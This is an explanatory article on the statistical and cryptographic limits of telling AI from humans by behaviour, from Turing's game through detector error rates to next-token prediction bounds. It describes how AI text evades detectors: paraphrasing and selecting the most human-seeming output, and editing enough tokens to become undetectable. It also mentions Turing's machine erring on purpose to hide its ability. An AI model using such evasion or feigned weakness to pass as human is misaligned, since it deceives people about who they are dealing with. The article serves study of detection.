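# Limits on telling capable AI from humans by their behaviour

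## What does it mean to tell an AI from a human by behaviour?

A behavioural test for AI is an attempt to decide whether a person or a machine is at the other end of a channel, using only what comes through it, such as text, speech, or clicks and keystrokes in a browser. The tester does not check identity documents or see who is there. Teachers run such a test when they judge from an essay whether a student wrote it, and ticket sites run one to decide whether to let a buyer through. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the idea in 1950 as a stand-in for the question of whether machines can think. Many of the people who now need to tell humans from machines run websites, exams or surveys, and few of them care whether the machine thinks.

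Telling AI from humans is a pressing problem because AI agents, which browse, post and buy with little step-by-step human direction, now act online in large numbers. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026 to bots of all kinds, and that the security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year. Such agents made up only 0.2% of the 9.8 million visitors counted in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026), but in a Microsoft study that Packer cites, a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout.

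### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to answer, with a question about a parlour game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, though it does her no good to insist that she is the woman, since the man can say the same. Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that the interrogator couldn't identify the players by voice. He then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

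In the best-known version of the Turing test, a judge faces one human and one machine and must say which is the human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) traces a two-player version to a proposal Turing made in 1952, with a jury in place of the interrogator. The two-player version is closer to ordinary life online, where people encounter strangers one at a time, without someone known to be human for comparison.

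In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine playing well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. Both the delay and the error are evidence for the interrogator, so a good imitator has to manage both. Turing also noticed that the game is asymmetric, since a machine can hide its strength at arithmetic, but a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and bad at it.

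Turing's forecast was statistical. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He specified a kind of judge, a length of conversation and an error rate, which people usually leave out when they talk about a machine "passing the Turing test".

### The experiment underneath

A test for telling an AI from a human by behaviour has five essential parts: a hidden source, which is either human or AI; a channel; a transcript, which is everything the judge observes in one test, including words, actions and timing; a judge, which may be a person or a program; and a verdict. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) represents a conversation as a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each x is a question and each y is its answer. The interrogator chooses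 each new question only after reading the previous answer.

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define the test as a game in a form borrowed from cryptography. A judge talks to a hidden party, which is equally likely to be the real thing or an imitator, and outputs a single bit as its guess. The "real thing" can be any agent, and they tried the game on nine language models imitating one another. The judge's success probability is taken over the choice of hidden party and any randomness the players use. It is a property of the whole game and not of any single conversation, in which a judge may spot a chatbot by luck.

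A binary verdict of "AI" or "human" doesn't fit some texts, because both contributed to them. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a writer who drafts alone and has an AI fix the grammar, another who takes the outline from an AI and writes every sentence, and a third who gets a machine draft and rebuilds each paragraph. Schnell's own article also has a mixed history, with early passages by a language model and later rewriting by hand. Anyone who trains or grades a detector has to decide which of these cases count as "AI" before its error rates can mean anything.

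### Counting the mistakes

A judge can mistake a human for an AI or an AI for a human. Schnell works through an example in which a hypothetical detector checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by an AI.

| Source | Flagged as AI | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Human | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of AI respondents that the judge correctly classes as AI, which is 95 out of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of humans that the judge wrongly classes as AI, which is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a judge who classes everyone as AI has a perfect detection rate. The distinguishing advantage is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0.90 in the table and zero for a judge who classes everyone as AI. Mitropolsky and colleagues, like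 many cryptographers, measure advantage as the success rate minus one half. The same detector scores 0.45 on that scale, so their figures must be doubled before they are compared with the ones here.

A student whose essay is flagged needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about 16%. That share depends on how common AI essays are. If half of the essays had come from an AI, the same detector would have been right in 95% of its flags. Flags could be wrong even more often on a website. In Packer's count, about 0.35% of visitors were AI agents once bots were excluded. A detector as good as the one in the table, applied to 10,000 such visitors, would catch about 33 agents and wrongly flag nearly 500 people.

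Most detectors produce a score, and somebody then picks the threshold above which a score counts as "AI". Lowering the threshold catches more AI but also flags more humans. AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random AI transcript scores as more AI-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful, but a detector with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold a site needs. Suppose 5% of people write in a way that scores above every AI, and the other 95% score below every AI. The AUROC is 0.95. If the site refuses to flag more than 1% of people, the threshold has to be higher than most of that 5% score, which is also higher than any AI scores, so the detector catches no AI.

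Human judges also have thresholds, in effect, because some are more inclined than others to suspect an AI. The percentage of answers they get right reflects both this leaning and their skill at telling AI from humans. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) estimates leaning and skill separately for people comparing humans with GPT-4 and GPT-5, using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology built for this purpose.

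All of these rates also depend on the population tested. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Those detectors are old now, but error rates still depend on the population. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) defines a machine as undetectable only relative to a stated context: the type of content, the humans the machine is compared with, the share of machine content, how serious each kind of mistake is, and the processing and classifiers available to the judge. Judges weigh mistakes differently. A business that values its users' goodwill will hesitate to show them extra CAPTCHAs (automated challenges meant to be easy for people and hard for machines), while a government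 agency worried about fraud may care more about the machines it misses.

### Four everyday versions

The simplest case is a finished text, such as an essay, a product review or a job application, which the judge can only read. Schnell describes the detector's problem as one of "reconstruction rather than interrogation".

In a live chat, the judge can choose each question in light of earlier answers, following up on an odd reply or dropping a line of questioning that reveals little. In principle this freedom cannot hurt, since the judge can still read from a fixed list, but it may not help much. A judge who only reads the transcript afterwards does not have it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models 557 pairs of conversations to judge, taken from an experiment with five-minute live chats. The models read the same words as the original interrogators but could not choose the questions.

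Most of the evidence in a browser session is non-linguistic. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the signals available to a web server into three kinds: those the visitor's software must send, such as an IP address; those it sends optionally, such as the name of the browser; and those the server generates, such as the time of the request. Many sites also record cursor movements. An IP address describes the connection rather than the visitor's behaviour, so bot detection in practice is seldom purely behavioural. Sites can also present a CAPTCHA, but each one slightly annoys real customers, so sites mostly rely on passive observation.

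A platform may also have watched an account for months before judging it. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues for this kind of continuous observation over "static, point-in-time checks". The transcript may hold thousands of actions, and a difference too faint to notice in one post might show up across a thousand. But whoever runs the account has had those months to do what they intended. Accounts can also change hands, or a person can start delegating to an agent partway through, and then the transcript no longer has a single source.

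Because of these differences, a result for one version applies to another only if there is an argument that it should. If nobody can tell a human's 200-word review from a machine's, that is very weak evidence that nobody could tell the two apart from a year of account history.

### Three claims that sound alike

"You can't tell AI from humans any more" can mean that people cannot distinguish the two, that current detectors cannot, or that no possible test could.

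Experiments can settle the claim about people, for given people and a given channel. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) provides evidence of this kind from a small Finnish-language test. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which is about what coin-tossing would give.

Automated detectors can do worse or better than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested people and nine AI models on the same spoken dialogues. People were right 73% of the time, while the models averaged 45%, and several of them labelled most of the dialogues human. Detectors do better when the difference is a statistical regularity that a program can count but a reader may never notice. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, whose detectors, built specially for graduate admissions exam essays, distinguished ChatGPT's essays from the candidates' almost perfectly.

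The claim that no test could tell AI from human is far stronger, because it covers judges that nobody has built or thought of. Mitropolsky and colleagues call the strict version statistical indistinguishability and point out that there is no good way to test it, since the possible contexts are endless. A single test that reliably beats chance would refute it, but no number of failed detectors can establish it. Establishing it requires a mathematical argument about how far the two sources overlap. Statisticians measure this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. Even a proof would hold only for the channel and transcript length it assumes, so it would not cover a test with one more question or another page of text.

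If no test could tell AI from humans through a given channel, people and detectors would fail there too. But the failure of some readers or of one detector doesn't show that detection is impossible in principle, though people often claim it does. Vendors make the opposite mistake when they treat a detector's success on this year's models as a guarantee that it will work on next year's.

### What a service may want to know

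Cloudflare's engineers write that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." If a ticket site used a flawless test to admit only humans, it would block an AI assistant booking one seat for its owner, which Cloudflare considers no different in any meaningful way from the owner booking by hand. It would also admit a tout who opens fifty accounts and types every word personally.

Whether a visitor is human is therefore only one of the things a service may need to know, and it is often a poor proxy for the others. A service running a poll or a free trial needs to know whether each visitor is a distinct person who has not already taken part under another name. Even a perfect test of humanity would not stop the tout, who is human all fifty times. Cloudflare notes that on today's web, a client blocked by a site can open a new account. Proof-of-personhood schemes are designed to address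 this problem by giving each real person one credential.

The remaining question is who is responsible for the conduct. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, observes that websites never used to have to separate "is this a person" from "is this agent allowed", and that permission is easier to grant when someone can be held to its terms. Schnell finds a similar gap in the classroom, where a student may clearly have written an essay and still have used forbidden help. Sites can identify the company behind some agents without a behavioural test, because OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business, among others, put cryptographic signatures on requests from their platforms. A site that finds a valid signature knows which company to complain to, but not who the agent was acting for.

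## How accurate can the best possible detector be?

The accuracy of the best possible detector depends on how much human and AI transcripts overlap and how much of a transcript the judge sees. Long-established statistical results, which hold for any two sources of data, show how both affect accuracy. These results assume an ideal judge, who knows exactly how often each source produces each possible transcript and has unlimited computing power. Real judges have neither advantage, so their error rate can't be lower than the ideal judge's.

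### One transcript

Suppose that a dating site sends every new member the same question, "Are you free on Friday?", and offers three replies. The humans and the AIs on the site choose them at these rates:

| Reply | Humans | AIs | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "No" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Let me check" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

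If half the members are AIs, a judge who sees one reply does best by guessing whichever source gives that reply more often: human for "Yes", AI for "Let me check", and either for "No". The reply comes from the other source in 45% of cases (half of 0.90), so the judge is right only 55% of the time.

The total of the last column, 0.90, is the overlap between the two sources. The remainder, 0.10, is the total variation distance (TV), and it equals the sources' largest gap on any event, here "Let me check" at 30% against 20%. The same reasoning works for essays or whole conversations, however many possible transcripts there are. When humans and AIs are equally common, the least possible error rate is

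(1 − TV) / 2.

Schnell derives this formula by imagining two lotteries over all possible essays, and concludes that their overlap "belongs to the statistical experiment, not to the ingenuity of the classifier". A better algorithm can bring a detector closer to the limit, but changing the limit requires a different observation, such as a longer text.

A second limit holds whether AIs are common or rare. At any fixed threshold, a detector flags some set of transcripts and passes the rest. Landing in the flagged set is an event like any other, so the two sources' probabilities of it can differ by at most TV. For AIs that probability is the detection rate, and for humans it is the false positive rate. Therefore

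detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

The essay detector described earlier, with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, is possible only if TV is at least 0.90. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) give the example of a plagiarism checker, which might need a detection rate above 90% while wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of students. That requires a TV above 0.89, so human and AI essays could overlap by less than 11%.

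Perfect detection requires a total variation distance (TV) of exactly 1, which means that no text the AI might produce could also be written by a human. Hardly any two sources of ordinary prose meet that condition, so "perfect detection is impossible" is true but of little use to a website. At a TV of 0.9999, detection is imperfect, but the ideal judge errs only once in 20,000 transcripts.

Sadasivan and colleagues also turned the second limit into a bound on AUROC. Picture a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. As the threshold moves, a detector traces a curve on this graph, and AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve can never rise more than TV above the diagonal, nor can the detection rate exceed 1. The part of the square that stays out of reach is at least a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from 1 gives

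AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. With a TV of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.875, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. A detector reaches the ceiling only if its ROC curve meets the limit at every threshold, which is not always possible. The best detector for the Friday question has an AUROC of 0.565. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that a detector can reach the ceiling, but only for an AI distribution they constructed for the purpose.

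### How evidence accumulates

A judge who sees many independent replies can use logarithms to add up the evidence. "Yes" is 1.25 times as likely from a human as from an AI, and the natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, so each "Yes" adds 0.22 towards "human". "Let me check" adds 0.41 towards "AI", and "No" adds nothing. When a human is replying, the net evidence towards "human" averages 0.03 per reply. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written D below.

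Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, applied this measure to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They imagined a judge who fixes a false positive rate and then catches as much AI text as possible. As the number of tokens n grows, the probability of missing an AI shrinks roughly as

exp(−nD),

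where D is the KL divergence per token. The decline is exponential because an AI text slips through only if it keeps up its resemblance to typical human text, and each further token is another chance to fail.

For a detector to miss only one AI text in 1,000, nD must reach about 6.9. If D is 0.01, that takes about 690 tokens, or roughly a page. If D is 0.001, it takes about 6,900. Detecting a model ten times closer to human writing therefore takes ten times as much text, but it is still possible.

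These figures are too optimistic for a judge who cares about false accusations. The formula omits the false positive rate, whose effect fades only in very long texts. For texts of ordinary length, a better estimate treats the total evidence as normally distributed, which is reasonable when each token adds a little.

| D per token | Tokens by the exponential rule, for 1 miss in 1,000 | Tokens by the normal approximation, for 1 miss in 1,000 and 1% false positives |
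|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 690 | 1,470 |
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 14,700 |

Suppose, as an extreme case, that humans make a certain slip once in every 1,000 tokens, an AI never makes it, and the two are otherwise identical. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of people, a judge must wait until 95% of humans have slipped, which takes about 3,000 tokens, before treating a clean record as a sign of AI. The exponential rule wrongly implies that the judge could catch every AI immediately, because D is infinite when one slip proves that the writer is human.

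### Short messages

A chat message may run to only 20 tokens, where an exponential rule is no use at all. Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, covers this case. It caps TV at the square root of half the KL divergence of the whole message:

TV ≤ √(nD/2).

If D is 0.001, a message of 20 tokens has a KL divergence of 0.02, so its TV is at most 0.1 and even the ideal judge is right at most 55% of the time. The cap on accuracy rises to 66% at 200 tokens and reaches 100% by 2,000 tokens, where the inequality no longer limits the judge. A small divergence guarantees that detection is poor, but detection can also be poor when the divergence is large. For example, the AI that never slips has an infinite D, yet a single token from it gives the judge almost no information.

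Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, uses Pinsker's inequality to argue that training will eventually make detection impossible. Training a language model on human text reduces its KL divergence from that text, and if the divergence falls to zero, TV must too. The inference is sound, but nobody has shown that the divergence reaches zero for any model, and at any value above zero a longer text may still reveal the source. Ganie also proposes an uncertainty principle for writing, under which text must become less natural as its authorship becomes more certain. The principle is modelled on Heisenberg's in physics and is not derived from the probabilities of texts.

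### The dispute of 2023

In 2023 two groups drew opposite conclusions from this mathematics. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection gets harder as models improve. They combined the AUROC bound with the assumption that more advanced models produce text closer to human text, which reduces the total variation distance (TV) between the two.

They had only thin evidence for the assumption. They trained small neural networks on three-token sequences from an artificial language, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the kind of web text it imitates. There are too many possible real sequences to estimate TV over them directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group. Again the larger models came closer. But this grouping discards most of what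 a detector might use and can only make two sources look more alike, so the experiment measured a reduced version of TV. The models were also already old.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound was too pessimistic, because a judge often has more than one text to go on. A Twitter account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If the posts in each collection are independent samples from one source, the TV between two collections approaches 1 as the number of posts grows, however small it is for a single post. This holds unless the two sources are identical.

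The proof only requires counting the event whose probability differs most between the two sources, which in the dating example is the reply "Let me check". If a judge asks the question 100 times, the expected number of such replies is about 20 from a human and 30 from an AI. A judge who draws the line at 25 will be wrong about one time in eight. If the judge asks 1,000 times, the expected counts are 200 and 300. A line at 250 is then about four standard deviations above the expected human count, and the proof guarantees that fewer than 1% of either group will fall on the wrong side.

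If the TV of a single sample is δ, on the order of 1/δ² samples are enough, so halving δ quadruples the number. For a δ of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, the calculation in the proof gives about 530 samples, but it wrongly assumes that every pair of sources can reach the AUROC ceiling. Without that assumption, guaranteeing an AUROC of 0.99 takes about 920 samples, though the number still grows on the order of 1/δ².

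Chakraborty and colleagues prove only that this many samples are enough, although they word their theorem as though this many were necessary. Sometimes far fewer will do. Suppose an AI mimics humans perfectly, except that one in ten of its messages contains a phrase no human ever uses. TV is again 0.1, but after 44 messages the chance that the phrase has not appeared is below 1%, and the judge never accuses a human. TV for a single message does not determine how fast evidence builds up, because rare, decisive clues add up faster than common, weak ones.

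The "impossibility" results of Sadasivan and colleagues and the "possibility" results of Chakraborty and colleagues are both correct, because they use the same inequality with different numbers. For one reply to the Friday question, TV is 0.1 and the ceiling on AUROC is 0.595. For 1,000 replies, TV is at least 0.98 and the ceiling is almost 1. Neither group proved that its conclusion holds for transcripts of every length. They disagreed about how much independent evidence a judge can expect to have. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey that sets the two results side by side. They observe that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application.

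Chakraborty and colleagues also found in experiments that the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as passages from news articles and Wikipedia grew longer. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. The first result fits the theory well. The second gain is surprisingly large, since adding two independent, equally informative, normally distributed scores would have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Some of the gain probably has another cause, so the experiment only weakly supports the claim that evidence from additional samples accumulates at the predicted rate.

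### When more text stops helping

Sadasivan and colleagues replied that the possibility result relies on independent samples, which judges seldom have. The sentences of an essay share a topic and a plan, so the tenth sentence may add little evidence to the first nine. Dependence can also help the judge. If two writers use every word equally often but arrange the words differently, a judge can tell them apart by word order but not by word counts. Independent tokens are therefore not always easier for a judge, although Varshney and colleagues treat them as the easy case. The difficulty depends on how much new evidence each token adds to everything before it.

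If that amount stays above some fixed level, evidence accumulates much as it does for independent samples, but it may fall below any such level. Schnell points out that longer text never makes an ideal judge less accurate, but need not drive the error to zero. If an AI differs from people only in how it opens a letter, making the letter longer doesn't help the judge. Varshney and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift as a text goes on and that one very long text is representative of its source. They concede that this assumption is not quite right.

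Chakraborty and colleagues offer a second theorem for documents made up of separate topics, where the sentences within a topic depend on one another. They conclude that detection remains possible for any δ above zero, but the proof doesn't show this. Its allowance for dependence grows with the length of the text, so a longer document helps only if δ is large enough compared with the dependence. With topics of ten sentences and a dependence of 0.1 on the theorem's scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee starts only when δ exceeds 0.18. Detection may well work below that level, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

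The formulas also assume that the judge knows both sources perfectly. A real judge can at least approach this for AI because, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) observes, anyone who builds a detector can query the AI systems and study their output. Nobody can do the same with a stranger, so the judge has to rely on what people in general write. People differ, which raises problems of fairness as well as accuracy. A detector that learns both distributions from examples will need more text than the formulas imply, and if the examples come from the wrong population, more text may only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

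The samples must also come from one source, and the judge must know that they do. A teacher usually has only one essay and can't reasonably ask for twenty more. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* compares this to verifying authorship without any earlier writing by the supposed author, which specialists in writing style have long found difficult. Even on social media, as Sadasivan and colleagues note, a person may write some of a bot's posts. Someone who controls many AI accounts can also exploit the requirement. A thousand posts from one account might expose it, but if a thousand accounts post once each, the judge must assess each account from a single post. The platform could still pool the posts to estimate what share came from AI, but that would not show which accounts to close.

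### Editing and evasion

An exponential rule with a fixed D also assumes that the source stays the same while the judge collects evidence. An operator who wants to avoid detection will change it. Sadasivan and colleagues ran an OpenAI detector on news-style text from OPT-1.3B, a small language model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 95.6% of the passages. After a second program paraphrased them, it caught 47.9%. When the attacker made five paraphrases of each passage and kept the one that the detector rated most human, it caught 24.4%. Selecting paraphrases this way creates a different source with a different D. The models and the detector are old, but the method works on any detector that an attacker can query.

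A judge needs more text to detect an AI when some of the AI's text is human-like. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a bound for AI text of which a share α is human-like, and the exponent in the bound is multiplied by (1 − α)². If half the text is human-like, the judge needs four times as much of it for the same guarantee.

Enough editing can remove all evidence that an AI wrote a text. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, found the exact boundary at which this happens in a model of writing that drops several of the assumptions above. Each token in their model depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and human writers are represented by a class of distributions instead of a single one. At each position, with probability ε, an editor replaces the AI's choice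 with any token, and may take the preceding text into account.

The boundary is ε = 1 − 1/r, where r is the largest factor by which the AI's probability for any token, in any context, exceeds that of the human writer it most resembles. If ε is at least this large, the right edits can make the AI's output follow that writer's distribution exactly, so no detector can tell the two apart, even with a transcript of unlimited length. Below the boundary, some test has worst-case error rates that both approach zero as the text grows, and its chance of missing an AI falls exponentially.

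For example, if no token is more than 10% likelier to come from the AI than from the writer, r is 1.1, and replacing one token in eleven is enough. If some token is twice as likely, the editor has to replace half of them. The required fraction depends on the token the AI overuses most relative to the writer, so an AI that is very human on average can still be hard to disguise completely. The editor must also make exactly the right edits, which would take precise knowledge of both distributions. A person who changes every eleventh word of a chatbot's draft is unlikely to come close to this.

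The test that works below the boundary is equally idealised, since it requires knowing the class of human writers and the amount of editing. But real detectors can use one part of its design, a limit on how much any one token can count towards "human", which prevents a few edited words from outweighing the rest of the text. Li and colleagues added such a limit to Binoculars, an existing detector, and tested it on AI text with a fifth replaced by human writing at random positions. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate rose by 27 percentage points.

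### Why nobody knows D for a chatbot

All the examples with a D of 0.01 or 0.001 are hypothetical. It might seem easy to find the true value, because developers constantly measure something closely related to D. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human text, they track its cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Varshney and colleagues write the relationship as

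cross-entropy = entropy of human language + D.

The entropy is the unpredictability of human writing, which would remain even for a perfect model, and D is the excess over it. Varshney and colleagues treat the entropy as a constant and give no value for it. Nobody knows it precisely enough to find D by subtraction.

Suppose that two models have cross-entropies of 1.80 and 1.75 on the same human text. The second model's D is lower by 0.05, whatever the entropy is. If the entropy is 1.74, the second model's D is 0.01, and by the exponential rule a detector needs 690 tokens to catch all but one in 1,000 of its texts. If the entropy is 1.60, D is 0.15 and the detector needs only 46 tokens. An error of 0.14 in the entropy estimate can therefore change the length of text needed from a couple of sentences to a page. Training losses alone can show that models are getting closer to human text, but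 not how close they are.

The loss also describes the pretrained model rather than the finished chatbot. After pretraining, developers train a chatbot further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This second stage rewards good answers over typical ones, so it moves the model away from the human distribution it had been learning to match. A person asked an obscure question in a chat might type "no idea, sorry", where a chatbot would write three tidy paragraphs. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly observe that writing assistants' text may be easier to detect because it is better than what most people write. Ganie's argument from training does not account for this second stage, in which matching human text is no longer the main objective.

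Whoever uses the model can then raise or lower D again. Schnell lists the prompt, the sampling settings and further fine-tuning among the things that change what a given model produces. An operator might fine-tune a model on real people's messages, or add a persona prompt telling it to speak as a particular kind of person. D therefore depends on the model, the prompt, the settings, the kind of conversation and the group of humans used for comparison.

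Experiments can still give a lower bound on TV, since no detector can have an advantage greater than TV. Even a detector that fails badly may provide one. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased AI text, the AUROC of a detector called DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A score far below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked the paraphrased text as more human than the human text. Reversing its rankings would give an AUROC of 0.748, which is possible under the AUROC bound only if TV is at least 0.29. The paraphrased text was therefore still measurably different from human writing, even though it had defeated the detector. Experiments cannot give an upper bound on TV, because a better detector might exist however many have failed.

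## What do cryptographic results add?

The limits described so far apply to an ideal judge with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers ask instead what a judge can do in a reasonable time. Two sources can differ so much that the ideal judge almost never errs, even though no test that can be run in a reasonable time does better than guessing. Cryptographers call such sources computationally indistinguishable. The claim that no test could tell AI from humans therefore has a strong version, about all tests, and a weaker one, about feasible tests. Only the weaker version matters to a website, because a website can only run feasible tests.

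### Feasible tests

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them. The ideal judge checks whether a string is on the list of possible outputs. A truly random string has at most a 2⁻⁸⁷² chance of being on the list, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is almost exactly 1. A real judge can't draw up the list, because a good generator allows no shortcut and trying every seed would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second.

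Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, gives the formal definition. Each source produces a string Xₙ or Yₙ for every value of a number n, which sets the scale of the problem. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test A that runs in polynomial time and every c > 0,

|Pr[A(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[A(Yₙ) = 1]| < 1/nᶜ

once n is large enough. The left side is the distinguishing advantage. "Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which is the usual stand-in for "feasible". The right side requires the advantage to shrink faster than one over any power of n, and cryptographers call such an advantage negligible. Statistical closeness puts the same requirement on all tests, feasible or not, so sources that are statistically close are always computationally indistinguishable as well. The generator shows that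 the reverse can fail.

The definition concerns what happens as n grows, so no experiment on a single chatbot could confirm that the chatbot meets it. Lynn's *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* gives a version for a fixed system, which requires that no test running within a set time t has an advantage of at least a set value ε.

All of this depends on an unproved assumption. Goldreich showed that two sources can be easy to generate, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable only if pseudorandom generators exist. These generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Even if they do, human and AI writing may not be such a pair of sources. A pseudorandom generator imitates coin flips, which are easy to describe precisely, but nobody has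 a comparable description of human writing.

### Prediction and detection

Before modern cryptography, people checked random-looking strings with statistical tests, such as counting the 0s and 1s or comparing the longest run with what chance would produce (Reyzin, *Pseudorandom Generators*). Passing these tests proves little. Lynn describes a simple generator that counts as random by this traditional standard, although anyone who sees a few dozen of its bits can work out the seed and predict the rest. AI text that gets past today's detectors may have a similar weakness that nobody has looked for.

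Nobody can try every feasible test, but the computer scientist Andrew Yao found that one kind is enough. If no feasible program can predict the next bit of a string noticeably better than chance, then no feasible test can tell the string from coin flips. Textbooks credit the theorem to a 1982 paper by Yao, but according to Reyzin, it isn't in that paper, and Yao seems to have found the proof later and never published it.

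A predictor is easy to turn into a test. If a program predicts a generator's next bit correctly 60% of the time, the test runs the program and checks its guess. The guess is right for 60% of the generator's strings and 50% of random ones, so the test has an advantage of 0.1.

Turning a test into a predictor takes more work. Consider a source that flips two fair coins, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and adds a third bit that makes the number of 1s even. It produces 000, 011, 101 and 110. A test that accepts any string with an even number of 1s accepts everything from this source and half of all random strings. Now start with three random bits and replace them, one at a time, with bits from the source:

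| String | Accepted by the test |
|---|---|
| Three random bits | 50% |
| First bit from the source, two random | 50% |
| First two bits from the source, one random | 50% |
| All three bits from the source | 100% |

The acceptance rate jumps at the third bit, so the third bit must be predictable. The predictor reads the first two bits, guesses the third at random and runs the test on the result. If the test accepts, the predictor keeps its guess. Otherwise, it switches. The predictor is always right in this example, and in general its chance of being right is one half plus the size of the jump.

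For a string of m bits, a test with advantage ε must produce at least one jump of ε/m or more. An advantage of 0.1 on 1,000 bits therefore guarantees only that some bit can be predicted with probability 0.5001, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

Yao's theorem suggests a connection with language models, because developers train them to predict the next token. Any test that can tell a model's text from human text must be using a pattern that the model could have predicted better.

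### Turning a test into a better model

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved a result of this kind for language models. The model has to imitate the distribution of its training text rather than coin flips. Each test is a program that reads a real document up to some point, looks at the next k tokens, and outputs 1 or 0. Those k tokens are either the document's own or the model's continuation from the same point. The test's advantage α is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuation than on the real one, averaged over documents and random cutting points.

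Suppose that a test outputs 1 on 30% of the model's continuations and 20% of the real ones, so α is 0.1. One can improve the model by multiplying the probability of every continuation that the test flags by e^(−α), which is about 0.905, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the simplest case, the flagged share of the model's output falls from 30% to about 28%. The model now gives more probability to what people actually wrote, so its next-token loss, the cross-entropy described earlier, falls too. Cao and Vempala proved that it falls by at least

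α² / (4k)

per token. If α is 0.1 and k is 100, that is 0.000025. The k is there because windows of k tokens overlap, and the model can correct only a set of windows that don't. Each corrected window gains at least α²/4 on average, spread over its k tokens.

Each correction may lower the loss by only 0.000025, but the loss can't fall below zero. A model that guesses uniformly among 100 characters starts with a loss of about 4.6, so it can be corrected at most about 184,000 times. After that, no test of this kind can have an advantage of 0.1.

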